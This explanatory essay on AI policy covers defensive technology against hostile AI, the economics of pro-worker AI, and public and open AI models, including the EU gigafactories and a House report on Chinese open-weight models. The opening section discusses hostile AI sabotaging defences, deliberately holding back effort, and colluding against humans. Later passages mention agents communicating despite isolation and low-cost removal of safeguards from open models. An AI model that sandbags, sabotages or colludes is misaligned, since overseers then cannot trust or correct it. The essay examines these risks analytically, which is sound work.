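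These numbers are guesses, and they assume that the measures work independently, that nearly everyone adopts them and that the AI does not design a disease to get around them. Buterin concedes that a biological war with AI would still be extremely dangerous. But a defence that would probably make the attack at least partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot of power to lose.

He expects software to favour defenders in the long run, because developers will be able to use AI to find bugs before release. Against manipulation, he wants people to have their own AI systems that run on their own devices and act in their interests. All of this works only if the hostile AI does not control every local security force, cannot hack all the defences at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist.

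In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) answered that nobody in the scenario learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. By the time AI can build the advanced defences, the most capable systems are already hostile. They could sabotage the defences, or put visible effort into every project except the ones that would stop them. Another commenter, Abram Demski, added that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, so no rival would build the defences they held back.

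Tom Davidson thought people might notice if an AI was holding back. Employees could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts write their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be suspicious, and the company could train the AI against holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that the employees would ever agree on what they were seeing, because a hostile AI's choices could look only slightly different from their own. He accepted that this would change if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it, with only a few worried people below them.

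They also disagreed about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson replied that six months might not be decisive, because factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that having several AI developers would not guarantee safety, because several hostile AIs might cooperate against humans and divide the gains. Such cooperation is easier to imagine after the Hugging Face break-in, where agents communicated although they were supposed to be isolated. Those agents were far less capable than the AIs in the scenario, however.

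The sabotage objection applies most strongly to defences that people plan to get from a future superintelligence, and much less to those they can install now. A hostile AI in 2030 would have had no part in making an air filter that a school bought in 2026, or in repairs that developers had already made to a program. People can also check some AI-made defences without trusting the AI. They can measure how many particles a filter removes, and a simple program can verify a mathematical proof that a piece of code meets its specification, although people still have to get the specification right.

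A personal AI that warns its owner about manipulation is much harder to check, because a subtly disloyal one could give good advice for years. That part of Buterin's plan needs alignment to succeed first. More time would help with both alignment and defences. Kokotajlo agreed that a later superintelligence would leave more room to develop and deploy them, and *My response to AI 2027* supports slowing superintelligence down, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

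## Can AI be steered toward helping workers instead of replacing them?

Better defences would protect people from criminals and hostile AI, but not from losing their jobs. A safe and obedient AI could still do someone's work for less than that person needs to live on. Some economists therefore want to promote *pro-worker AI*, which makes human skill more valuable. They want governments to use grants, taxes and purchasing to make alternatives to automation more attractive, without forbidding automation.

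The fullest account is *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026). They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Many useful technologies do not meet this definition.

### Five kinds of technological change

Expertise earns good pay only if it is both useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by how they change the value of such expertise:

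| Kind of change | What it does | Example | Effect on workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour-augmenting | Makes people faster at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper | Mixed, because prices may fall |
| Capital-augmenting | Improves a machine already in use | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Mixed, because prices may fall |
| Automating | Gives people's tasks to a machine | Robot that installs cable | Existing expertise loses value |
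| Expertise-levelling | Lets less-trained people do an expert's task | Clip-on sensor that replaces a blood test for oxygen | Newcomers gain, and experts may lose |
| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks in buildings | New expertise gains value |

A better tool can leave workers worse off by lowering the price of their work. Suppose an electrician installs 100 metres of cable a day at $5 a metre and earns $500. A new tool doubles the output to 200 metres, but every competitor buys it too, and the price falls to $2. The electrician now earns $400 for twice the output, and most of the gain goes to customers.

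New tasks avoid this problem because they create demand for skills that few people have yet. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is the main reason two centuries of automation have not driven workers' share of income toward zero. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

They describe creating new tasks as the only "unambiguously pro-worker" kind of change, one that creates only winners. Their own evidence is more mixed. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was in skilled factory and office jobs, close to the work machines were taking over. After 1980, it shifted toward professional and managerial jobs that often require a degree, so it did little for the factory workers and clerks whom machines displaced. New work can also pay badly. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and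 2024, but most were in warehouses and delivery and needed skills many people already had.

### Two tools for an aircraft mechanic

About 161,000 people in the United States maintain and repair aircraft, and their median pay was $79,000 in 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine different AI tools that an airline could buy for these workers.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a hard hat with cameras, microphones and heat sensors. It tells the wearer what to do at every step, so a person with no certificate can do the repair. The wearer does the manual work until robots can do that too. An airline that uses it no longer needs trained mechanics, so it has no reason to pay for training, and wages fall even if it hires more people.

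The other tool, the AMT Assistant, leaves decisions to a trained mechanic, who uploads photographs, notes and diagnostic data. The assistant asks questions, recommends tests and fills in the paperwork. It also generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. Mechanics learn faster and can deal with rare faults they could not have handled alone.

An airline could probably build both tools on the same AI model. They differ in who exercises judgment and whether the worker learns anything. But even the assistant may hurt some experienced mechanics, because it lets beginners do work that used to require experience. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only one tool in the example, AMT Liftoff, unequivocally pro-worker. It retrains aircraft mechanics to work on spacecraft, a job that almost nobody holds yet. They admit that such tools may be rare, so governments that supported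 only these might not find many.

Some companies already use AI tools that help workers, but there is little evidence of how these tools affect pay. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has an assistant that reportedly halved the time engineers need for maintenance reports, but nobody has data on its effect on wages. The best-measured case is a tool that a Chinese delivery platform added in 2024, which converts speech to text and back so that couriers with hearing impairments can phone customers. These couriers had received worse reviews than others with similar experience. After the platform added the tool, the gap in reviews closed and they outperformed their colleagues. The tool was a clear success, but it removed an obstacle that most workers do not have.

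### Why companies might choose the wrong tools

Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why companies may not buy pro-worker tools, even if the tools make employees more productive. The strongest reason concerns bargaining power.

Suppose a company sells $100 million of goods a year. Its workers have knowledge that is hard to replace, so they can demand $40 million in pay, and the owners keep $60 million. The owners could switch to an automated process that produces only $95 million of goods but costs $25 million in wages and machines. The company would produce less, but its owners would keep $70 million, $10 million more than before. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2020) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model in which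 companies make workers easier to replace even when doing so somewhat reduces efficiency.

AI developers have their own reasons to favour automation. Leading companies already know how to build and sell software that cuts labour costs, and start-ups build what those companies might buy. Many researchers also want to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly everything. To them, an assistant for electricians can look like a distraction. These explanations are plausible but harder to test, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that their evidence about where AI investment goes is anecdotal.

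The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, thinks the emphasis on technology is a mistake. Its *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes weak wage growth to policies that gave employers too much power, and recommends strengthening workers' bargaining position. The two accounts still overlap, because an employer with less power over its workers also finds it harder to profit from making them replaceable.

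### Nine policies, grouped by how they work

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine directions for policy:

| Mechanism | Proposals |
| --- | --- |
| Public money and purchasing | Promote pro-worker AI in health care and education; hire AI experts in government; fund research on how people and AI can work together; make publicly funded teams compete for prizes |
| Taxes | Tax employing and training people no more heavily than buying equipment or software |
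| Bargaining power and competition | Enforce antitrust law more strictly; give workers a say in how employers use AI |
| Legal rights and permissions | Protect people whose work companies use to train AI; relax licensing rules so that more people can do skilled tasks with AI's help |

Government purchasing may be the most powerful of these. Government insurance programmes paid for 43 percent of American health care in 2023, and public money covers about 92 percent of school spending. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic records, and the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. The government could use its spending in the same way to promote AI tools that help nurses and teachers, but it would first have to identify them.

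Changing taxes requires less knowledge than deciding which software is good for workers. Suppose a worker can do a job for $50,000 and software can do it for $52,000. If taxes add 25 percent to the cost of the worker and 5 percent to the cost of the software, the worker costs the company $62,500 and the software costs $54,600, so the company automates even though the software is more expensive before tax. Equal tax rates would remove that distortion.

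The licensing proposal shows how easily the aims can conflict. If nurses could use AI to do more of what doctors do, patients would pay less and nurses could earn more, but doctors would face new competition. Acemoglu and colleagues do not count this kind of expertise-levelling as unambiguously pro-worker.

Most of the nine policies leave companies free to automate but change what they pay or earn. Stricter antitrust enforcement and new legal rights over training data are closer to control, since companies cannot refuse them. Acemoglu's later *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026) recommends a shorter list of policies: equal taxes on labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market that pays experts for good data.

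### What is an invention worth to everyone else?

The latest version of the model, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, asks which inventions a society should encourage if it cares about who gets the benefits. In the simplest case, competition leads companies to choose whatever adds most to total output. No single company considers how its choice affects wages across the economy. An invention's private value is then the total income it adds, while its social value also depends on who receives that income. A simplified version of their formula for the difference is

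social value − private value = Σᵢ (gᵢ − 1) × Σₕ Δwₕ ℓᵢₕ

- i stands for a person, and h for anything that earns income, such as unskilled labour, skilled labour or capital.
- Δwₕ is how much the invention changes the payment for one unit of h.
- ℓᵢₕ is how much of h person i supplies.
- gᵢ is how much society values an extra dollar for person i, where 1 is the average.

The second sum is the change in person i's income. The weight gᵢ is usually higher for poor people, because an extra dollar makes more difference to them, but it also depends on how much priority a society wants to give each group. Someone who values every dollar equally, no matter who receives it, would set every gᵢ to 1, and the gap would disappear.

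Suppose two inventions each add $10 million a year to total income. One assists warehouse workers, and the other replaces some of them. Suppose also that society values an extra dollar for workers at 1.2 and an extra dollar for the owners of capital at 0.4.

| | Assistant | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in workers' income | +$8 million | −$5 million |
| Change in owners' income | +$2 million | +$15 million |
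| Private value | $10 million | $10 million |
| Social value | 1.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = $10.4 million | 1.2 × (−5) + 0.4 × 15 = $0 |

The two inventions have the same private value, but the replacement has no social value by this society's standards. The ideal tax on each invention is its private value minus its social value, which means a $10 million tax on the replacement and a $0.4 million subsidy for the assistant.

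Korinek and Stiglitz find that, in the model, better machines can raise wages more than tools that make workers faster if labour and capital work best together and are hard to swap for each other. As with the electrician, enabling each worker to do more may lower the price of the work.

Their draft also considers how many tasks to automate, which gives a sense of how much output steering might sacrifice. Suppose companies would automate 40 percent of tasks, and owners would get 40 percent of all income as a result. A planner who gives workers' well-being three times the weight of owners' would automate only about 32 percent, if well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Output would fall by a little over 1 percent, workers' income would rise by about 11 percent, and owners' income would fall by about 20 percent. Output would fall so little because a slight change in automation makes little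 difference near the point where output is highest. But these figures assume the planner can set the level of automation exactly, which no real government can.

### When redistribution does more

If governments could move money between people at no cost, they would have little reason to steer technology. In the warehouse example, they could allow the replacement and transfer $13 million from owners to workers. Workers would then be $8 million better off and owners $2 million, the same as with the assistant. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) argues more generally that as long as AI raises total income, transfers can leave even the workers it replaces better off. But the paper assumes that people work the same amount however heavily the government taxes them, so taxes don't reduce total income.

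In practice, transfers lose some money to administration and to people changing their behaviour to avoid tax. If a quarter of the $13 million were lost, workers would gain only $4.75 million. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore conclude that steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient. Redistribution can also be politically unreliable, since voters who fund a transfer one year may cancel it the next.

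As AI lowers the market value of labour, the case for steering first gets stronger and then weaker. Workers become poorer, so each extra dollar in wages does more good. But total wages also shrink, so a technology that raises them by a given percentage brings in fewer dollars. Invented figures for a policy that raises wages by 5 percent show how these effects combine:

| Total wages | Gain from a 5 percent rise | Extra social value of each dollar | Benefit of steering |
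| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 0.2 | $1 billion |
| $60 billion | $3 billion | 0.6 | $1.8 billion |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 1.0 | $0.5 billion |

Here "extra social value" is g − 1, the amount by which society values a worker's dollar above an average one. Its growth is limited because people whose wages collapse must get income elsewhere, usually from the state. If labour earns nothing, a 5 percent raise is worth nothing. That is why Korinek and Stiglitz find a threshold beyond which governments should rely more on redistribution. They also think technology should then be used to make life better rather than to make workers more productive.

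Nobody knows when an economy would reach that threshold. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek recommends steering AI now while building new ways to share income. He suggests, for example, a small universal income that grows automatically as labour's share of the economy's income falls.

A government might need to redistribute income long before most work disappears. A reply to Acemoglu in Boston Review accepts that AI will not make most people redundant, but considers a future in which 15 or 20 percent of people cannot find work. Most people would still be earning wages, so the tax base to support the rest would be large. This makes redistribution a serious alternative to steering AI, even for people who expect AI to progress slowly.

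### Is clean energy a good precedent?

Supporters of steering can cite solar power as a case where governments changed the direction of a technology. For decades, governments subsidised solar panels that could not compete with coal, and solar power is now often the cheapest source of new electricity.

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) explains why such support may only need to be temporary. In its model, the economy can use "dirty" or "clean" inputs, and researchers choose which to improve. If the dirty technology is ahead, researchers can earn more by improving it, so it stays ahead, which economists call *path dependence*. A subsidy can move researchers to the clean technology until it catches up, after which they will keep improving it without help.

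Suppose the dirty technology has a productivity of 100 and the clean one 50, and that whichever technology researchers work on improves by 10 percent a year. If a subsidy moves them all to the clean technology, it catches up in a little over seven years. If the government waits ten years first, the dirty technology reaches 259, and catching up then takes about 17 years. Delay is harmful in the model because it lengthens this catch-up period. The best policy combines research subsidies with a carbon tax, since a tax alone would have to be excessively high.

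Pro-worker AI has the same problem of path dependence, because developers keep improving the kind of software they already sell. But the two cases differ in several ways.

In the climate model, temporary support is enough only if clean and dirty inputs can easily replace each other. Electricity works the same wherever it comes from, so a buyer will switch as soon as solar power is cheaper. But an employer who wants to stop paying wages may not accept an AI assistant that keeps the worker employed, however good the assistant becomes.

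Carbon emissions are also much easier to measure than a tool's effect on workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson compare an AI assistant that advises cleaners and checks their work with the app that Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers. They suspect that the two use much the same technology but differ in what their designers intended. An inspector cannot tell from an app's code whether a manager will use it to support workers or to watch them.

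The most serious difference from clean energy is that progress on AI that helps workers may also advance AI that replaces them. A better solar panel doesn't improve a coal plant, but a better AI model can improve both an assistant and the system that replaces its user. The assistant may even speed up the replacement, since its developer can train an AI on the decisions experts make while using it. A subsidy could therefore fund pro-worker tools for years without giving them a lasting lead over AI that replaces workers.

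Competition between countries adds another difficulty, because a country that taxed automation heavily might import products from countries that did not. By contrast, an earlier version of the climate paper found that regulation in rich countries alone might be enough to avert environmental disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes.

### Can anyone tell which AI is pro-worker?

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. It requires a technology to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people the same abilities makes it less scarce. Gans compares this with education. Literate people earned a premium when few others could read. Universal schooling largely removed that premium, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for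 workers.

Gans also doubts that anyone can predict what a tool will do. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI that helps teachers understand each pupil's difficulties, which they hope will lead schools to want more teachers. Gans points out that the same tool might let less-qualified people teach, making it an expertise-levelling technology. He would start by asking what the market fails to price, as it does with pollution, but he finds no clear answer in their paper. He sees their policies as a laundry list of mostly unobjectionable ideas.

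Driving illustrates his point. In slides from 2022, Korinek and Stiglitz praise Google Maps for enabling millions of people to earn a living as drivers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson do not consider ride-hailing pro-worker, because apps made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets worthless and lowered their pay. Both descriptions are accurate, and which group of drivers matters more depends on one's values.

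Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI* that the effect on labour depends on the economy, not the tool. Suppose AI halves the labour needed to make a product. If the lower price leads customers to buy three times as much, employers need 50 percent more labour. If customers buy only 1.5 times as much, employers using the same technology need 25 percent less. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

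The best reply to Gans is that some of the proposed policies do not depend on these predictions. A government can stop taxing labour more heavily than software without knowing what any tool will do. There is also a clear market failure when companies give up output to weaken their workers' bargaining position. Where a prediction is necessary, a government can run a trial and measure pay, as researchers measured the couriers' reviews, before spending a lot of money.

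The paradox is less damaging than it looks. Education has mixed effects on people who already have the skill, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say much the same about expertise-levelling tools without opposing them. Demand for a skill can also grow faster than supply, so that it pays more even as more people have it. But Gans is right that "pro-worker" is a poor label for choosing which products to subsidise. The weights in the Korinek-Stiglitz model are more useful because a policymaker using them has to specify who gains, who loses and how much each group matters. The model also answers Gans's question about market failure. In its simplest version the market is already efficient, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing, so the case for steering rests on fairness and on the cost of redistribution.

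The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, objects to the goal itself. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) argues that societies get rich by doing old tasks with less labour, and that many of these jobs are dull or painful. It cites government figures showing that about 66 percent of workers who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again when surveyed, and that most of those who found full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. These figures are a good reason not to treat every lost job as a permanent loss. But about a third of the workers were not working when surveyed, and the figures come from an economy in which most occupations were still hiring. If AI replaced people in many occupations at once, fewer of them would find new work.

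### Does AI collaborate better than it automates?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson predict that in most cases AI "will prove more effective at collaboration than at automation". They argue that an automated system has to be nearly flawless because nobody is there to catch its mistakes. A collaborative tool such as a stethoscope can be useful without being perfect, because the doctor still makes the diagnosis.

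The break-ins of summer 2026 support part of this argument, since they are a good reason to supervise AI agents. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu argued that the debate about AI wrongly equates autonomous, goal-driven behaviour with intelligence. He thinks AI laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence.

In software, however, AI has automated far more than the prediction suggests. It now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and with hardly any human steering, Claude Mythos Preview found serious flaws in browsers and operating systems that people use every day. Acemoglu was therefore already out of date when he described AI's coding achievements in his July essay as confined to laboratory conditions, where the context is clear.

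The argument about reliability fails here because automation can cost less than a person, even counting the cost of mistakes, without being nearly flawless. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and gets it wrong 2 percent of the time, while an AI does it for $5 and gets it wrong 5 percent of the time. The AI saves $95 per task but makes three more mistakes per hundred, so it is cheaper whenever a mistake costs less than about $3,170. A company would use it to update a website but not to inspect an aircraft engine. Inexpensive checking also helps, as when Anthropic's reviewers discarded the findings that were not real flaws.

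People still had a role in these projects. AI created new tasks requiring expertise for the overloaded volunteers who maintain open-source software, but most of them earned nothing extra. The attack on HAWK was a collaboration between one researcher and an AI. But if one person with an AI can do the work of ten, employers will need fewer experts unless demand grows tenfold, so a tool that helps the people who keep their jobs can still replace their colleagues.

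Collaboration between people and AI also has to produce better results than AI alone. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that some teams of people and AI do worse than either does alone, and they want more research on how to design better ones. In such cases, an employer who cares only about results will remove whichever performs worse alone, and as models improve, that will more often be the person.

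Software is unusually easy to automate because a program can often test whether another program works. The authors themselves listed coding among the jobs that AI would probably automate. Their prediction looks much stronger for mechanics, nurses and teachers, whose mistakes can be serious and hard to notice, and whose work involves physical skill or personal trust. Acemoglu's July forecast that AI could fully replace less than 5 percent of work within ten years is harder to defend given what agents can already do on a computer, even if employers adopt AI slowly.

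If AI automates most work sooner than these economists expect, pro-worker tools will be useful for less time, but they can still be worth the money. A training tool that pays for itself in two years is worth building even if the job disappears in five. Funding a four-year degree or redirecting a whole industry is a riskier investment, and governments that rely on either will also need a plan for people whose work loses its value anyway.

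## Can publicly run and open AI offer a better alternative?

Subsidizing pro-worker tools still relies on companies to build them. Supporters of public AI want governments or non-profits to provide some AI themselves. A post on the OECD's AI policy site suggests two tests: public AI should serve a stated public purpose, and the public should have some control over it, for example through oversight or funding.

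An open-weight model can fail both tests. Anyone can download it, but the company that made it decides whether to publish a better one next year. A public body could also run a model as an online service and keep the weights secret.

### What could a public provider do that companies don't?

A public provider could build AI systems that are worth more to society than they would earn. Suppose 200,000 people speak a language that no speech-recognition system supports, and building one that does would cost $3 million. If the system is worth $20 to each speaker, the total benefit is $4 million. But a company that could collect only $5 from each speaker would lose $2 million, so it would not build it.

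A public model can also set a standard. If its developers publish what they trained it on, a hospital choosing between suppliers can ask why a company won't do the same. This pressures companies only if enough buyers care about the answer.

A public model also makes it harder for companies to overcharge customers, even those who never switch to it. Suppose a company's model is worth $30 a month to a customer, and a public model is worth $18 and costs $5. The public model would leave the customer $13 better off, so the customer will prefer it if the company charges more than $17. If the company's model improves until it is worth $60 and the public one stays the same, the company can charge up to $47. A public model can therefore limit prices even if it is worse than its rivals, but it limits them less as it falls further behind.

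The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) likens shared training data to an open Library of Alexandria. The comparison suits data, since a good collection of texts stays useful for decades. It doesn't suit models, because a two-year-old model performs far worse than a new one. Every answer from a model also uses computing power, whereas one more reader costs a library almost nothing.

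### Models, data and tools

In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, one of the most complete public models so far. It is a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on a public supercomputer using text in more than 1,000 languages. Its developers published the weights, the training code and documentation of the data, so outsiders can examine what went into the model. Most companies that release open weights do not allow this. Apertus passes both of the OECD post's tests, but it was behind the best commercial models when it came out, and those have improved greatly since.

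Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and philanthropies, funds other people's projects. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million and aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*. One of its priorities is wider access to locally relevant data in areas such as health care. American foundations have a smaller pooled fund, Humanity AI. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reported $8 million in grants to a first group of organisations and $10 million reserved for an open call. Grants of this size can pay for datasets and independent research, but not for training frontier models.

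Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, runs Common Voice, a free dataset of speech recorded by volunteers. It covers more than 100 languages, including many that companies have little reason to serve. In 2023 Mozilla also committed $30 million to Mozilla.ai, a company that builds open-source AI tools.

Such tools matter because few people can do anything with a file of model weights. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open weights are "inert" without computing power, software and engineers to adapt them. It also notes that a company running a popular chatbot can learn from millions of conversations, while the lessons from an open model stay scattered among the thousands of organisations running their own copies. Public institutions could pool these lessons, though they would need users' consent and good privacy protection.

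### Europe's gigafactories

The largest public scheme is the EU's plan for seven very large computing centres, called AI "gigafactories". McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported that each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. The EU hopes that €10 billion of public money will attract €20 billion from private investors. Together, the sites would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres.

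The public will not own most of the EU's AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that private consortia will pay to build the centres, at €4 billion to €5 billion or more each, while the EU and its member states promise to buy computing time once they open. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them. If the equipment costs €3 billion, for example, the EU can promise up to €510 million. With the same amount from the states, public purchases would cover about a third of the equipment's cost.

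Most of the EU's own money is also uncertain. Open Future, a think tank that supports public AI, counts €1 billion committed so far, while another €4 billion depends on the EU's budget after 2027. Operators will have to find other customers, and the rules allow these to include big foreign cloud companies. The services those companies sell from the sites "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Europe designed the project to reduce its dependence on American technology companies, but the project may need them as customers. It will also run on American chips (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

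The scheme has no results yet. Bids were due on November 12 (The Portugal Brief, 2026, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*). By late October nobody had bid, and the European Commission extended the deadline to December 3 (Economía Digital, 2026, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*). The lack of early bids is weak evidence of failure, because consortia rarely file such complicated applications weeks ahead. Catalonia's government approved a land sale for one bid in November (Segre, 2026, *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA*). But environmental groups and a trade union are campaigning to stop that site, which would use as much electricity as 180,000 homes (Alexandre, 2026, *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars*).

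Europe already runs public supercomputers successfully, and researchers can use them without waiting for the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that one of them, JUPITER, is among the ten most powerful in the world and that another machine in its class is due in 2027.

### How computing time can favour beneficial research

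A government with computing time to give away can influence what people build. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why this works better with computing power than with data or algorithms. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but a chip in use by one project is unavailable to others, and its owner can track who uses it and for how long. The paper lists speeding up beneficial AI relative to other AI as one use of this influence.

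A typical scheme works roughly like this:

1. The operator announces how much time is available and what kind of work it wants, such as medical research.
2. A team applies, explaining its aim, how many chip-hours it needs and what it will publish.
3. Technical staff check that the software will run on the machine and that the request is realistic.
4. Independent reviewers rank the proposals, and the operator awards time until it runs out.
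5. The team trains or tests its model while the operator tracks how many hours it uses.
6. The team reports its results and publishes whatever the award requires, such as the model or its data.

The ranking matters most. Reviewers naturally ask which project would do the most good, but some applicants would go ahead without public help. Invented figures for three proposals show the difference this makes:

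| Project | Chip-hours | Public benefit | Chance it would happen anyway | Added benefit per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer-service start-up | 500,000 | $20 million | 90 percent | $4 |
| Crop-disease detector for small farms | 200,000 | $5 million | 20 percent | $20 |
| Tests for hidden goals in AI models | 100,000 | $3 million | 50 percent | $15 |

An operator with 500,000 hours would add an expected $2 million of benefit by choosing the start-up. Choosing the other two projects instead would add $5.5 million and leave 200,000 hours unused.

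No real panel knows these numbers, and a start-up has an incentive to say it can't manage without help. But reviewers can ask for evidence, such as whether investors have turned the project down. A commercial cloud company has no reason to ask, because it earns the same whether or not the customer would have bought the computing time elsewhere.

### Can a public provider keep up?

Competing at the frontier looks unrealistic for most governments. Current AI's first $400 million would pay for less than a tenth of one gigafactory, and the gigafactories are not due to open until mid-2028 (Andrei Stan, 2026, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*). That gives private developers more than a year to pull further ahead.

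Many supporters of public AI do not want a race. Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* recommends coordinating existing computing centres, datasets and open models instead of trying to own every part. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* recommends that the EU support a family of open-source models that others can build on. It treats AI as a normal technology and argues that predictions of imminent human-level AI distract from how people already use it. On that view, falling behind looks less serious, but AI has advanced so quickly that a government would be unwise to assume the frontier will move slowly.

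A US congressional investigation into Chinese AI offers better evidence that a model can be useful without being the best. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report by their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The chairs announced it under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), and are openly hostile to American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. But they found that companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading systems.

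Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. A public model of similar quality could probably do much of this work.

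But such a model would have to compete with ones that are already free. The chairs say that state funds and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. They also cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and replicate their abilities. If so, an honest public provider would face higher costs than the companies it wants to match.

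### What if an open model turns out to be dangerous?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas a company can switch off an online service. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but according to the House report, removing these safeguards from an open model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing power.

The report also describes how quickly dangerous abilities have reached open models. In September 2026, an American developer found that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier, so the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders lasted about that long for this ability. Soon afterwards, attackers broke into several large South Korean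 banks and other financial institutions. The chairs cite public reports of an attacker using a Chinese open-source tool with a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Nobody knows whether the attacker would have failed without it.

Supporters of open models can answer that a new release adds danger only if it can do harm that existing open models cannot. Apertus, for example, gives a hacker nothing that Zhipu's model does not. This is a good defence of publishing weaker models, but it is a poor general rule because small increases compound. If each developer may release a model 10 percent more capable than the best one available, ten releases make the best open model about 2.6 times as capable (1.1¹⁰), even though no single release looks reckless. A fixed limit would avoid this. For example, a public developer could refuse to publish any model that helps an amateur make a biological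 weapon, whatever other developers have released.

An open model can't be recalled, which also protects its users. When the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's models in June, the public lost access to them. Nobody could have cut off an organisation running an open model on its own computers. The House chairs warn that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Those are serious risks for a company that needs future versions, but it could keep running the copy it already has.

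Replacing a model can still be hard. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one it had built into a larger system. The chairs compare this with the American networks that installed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and later needed a $5 billion federal programme to remove it. They add that a model is harder to trace than equipment, because people can adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. But the committees acknowledge that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

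The chairs made 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times before the report came out, quoted experts who called the investigation political and warned that it would raise costs for American businesses. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the warning about costs follows from the chairs' own finding that companies choose Chinese models partly for their price. An American alternative would reduce that problem, but it would not reduce misuse, because criminals could strip the safeguards from an American open model just as easily.

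### Could governments misuse public AI?

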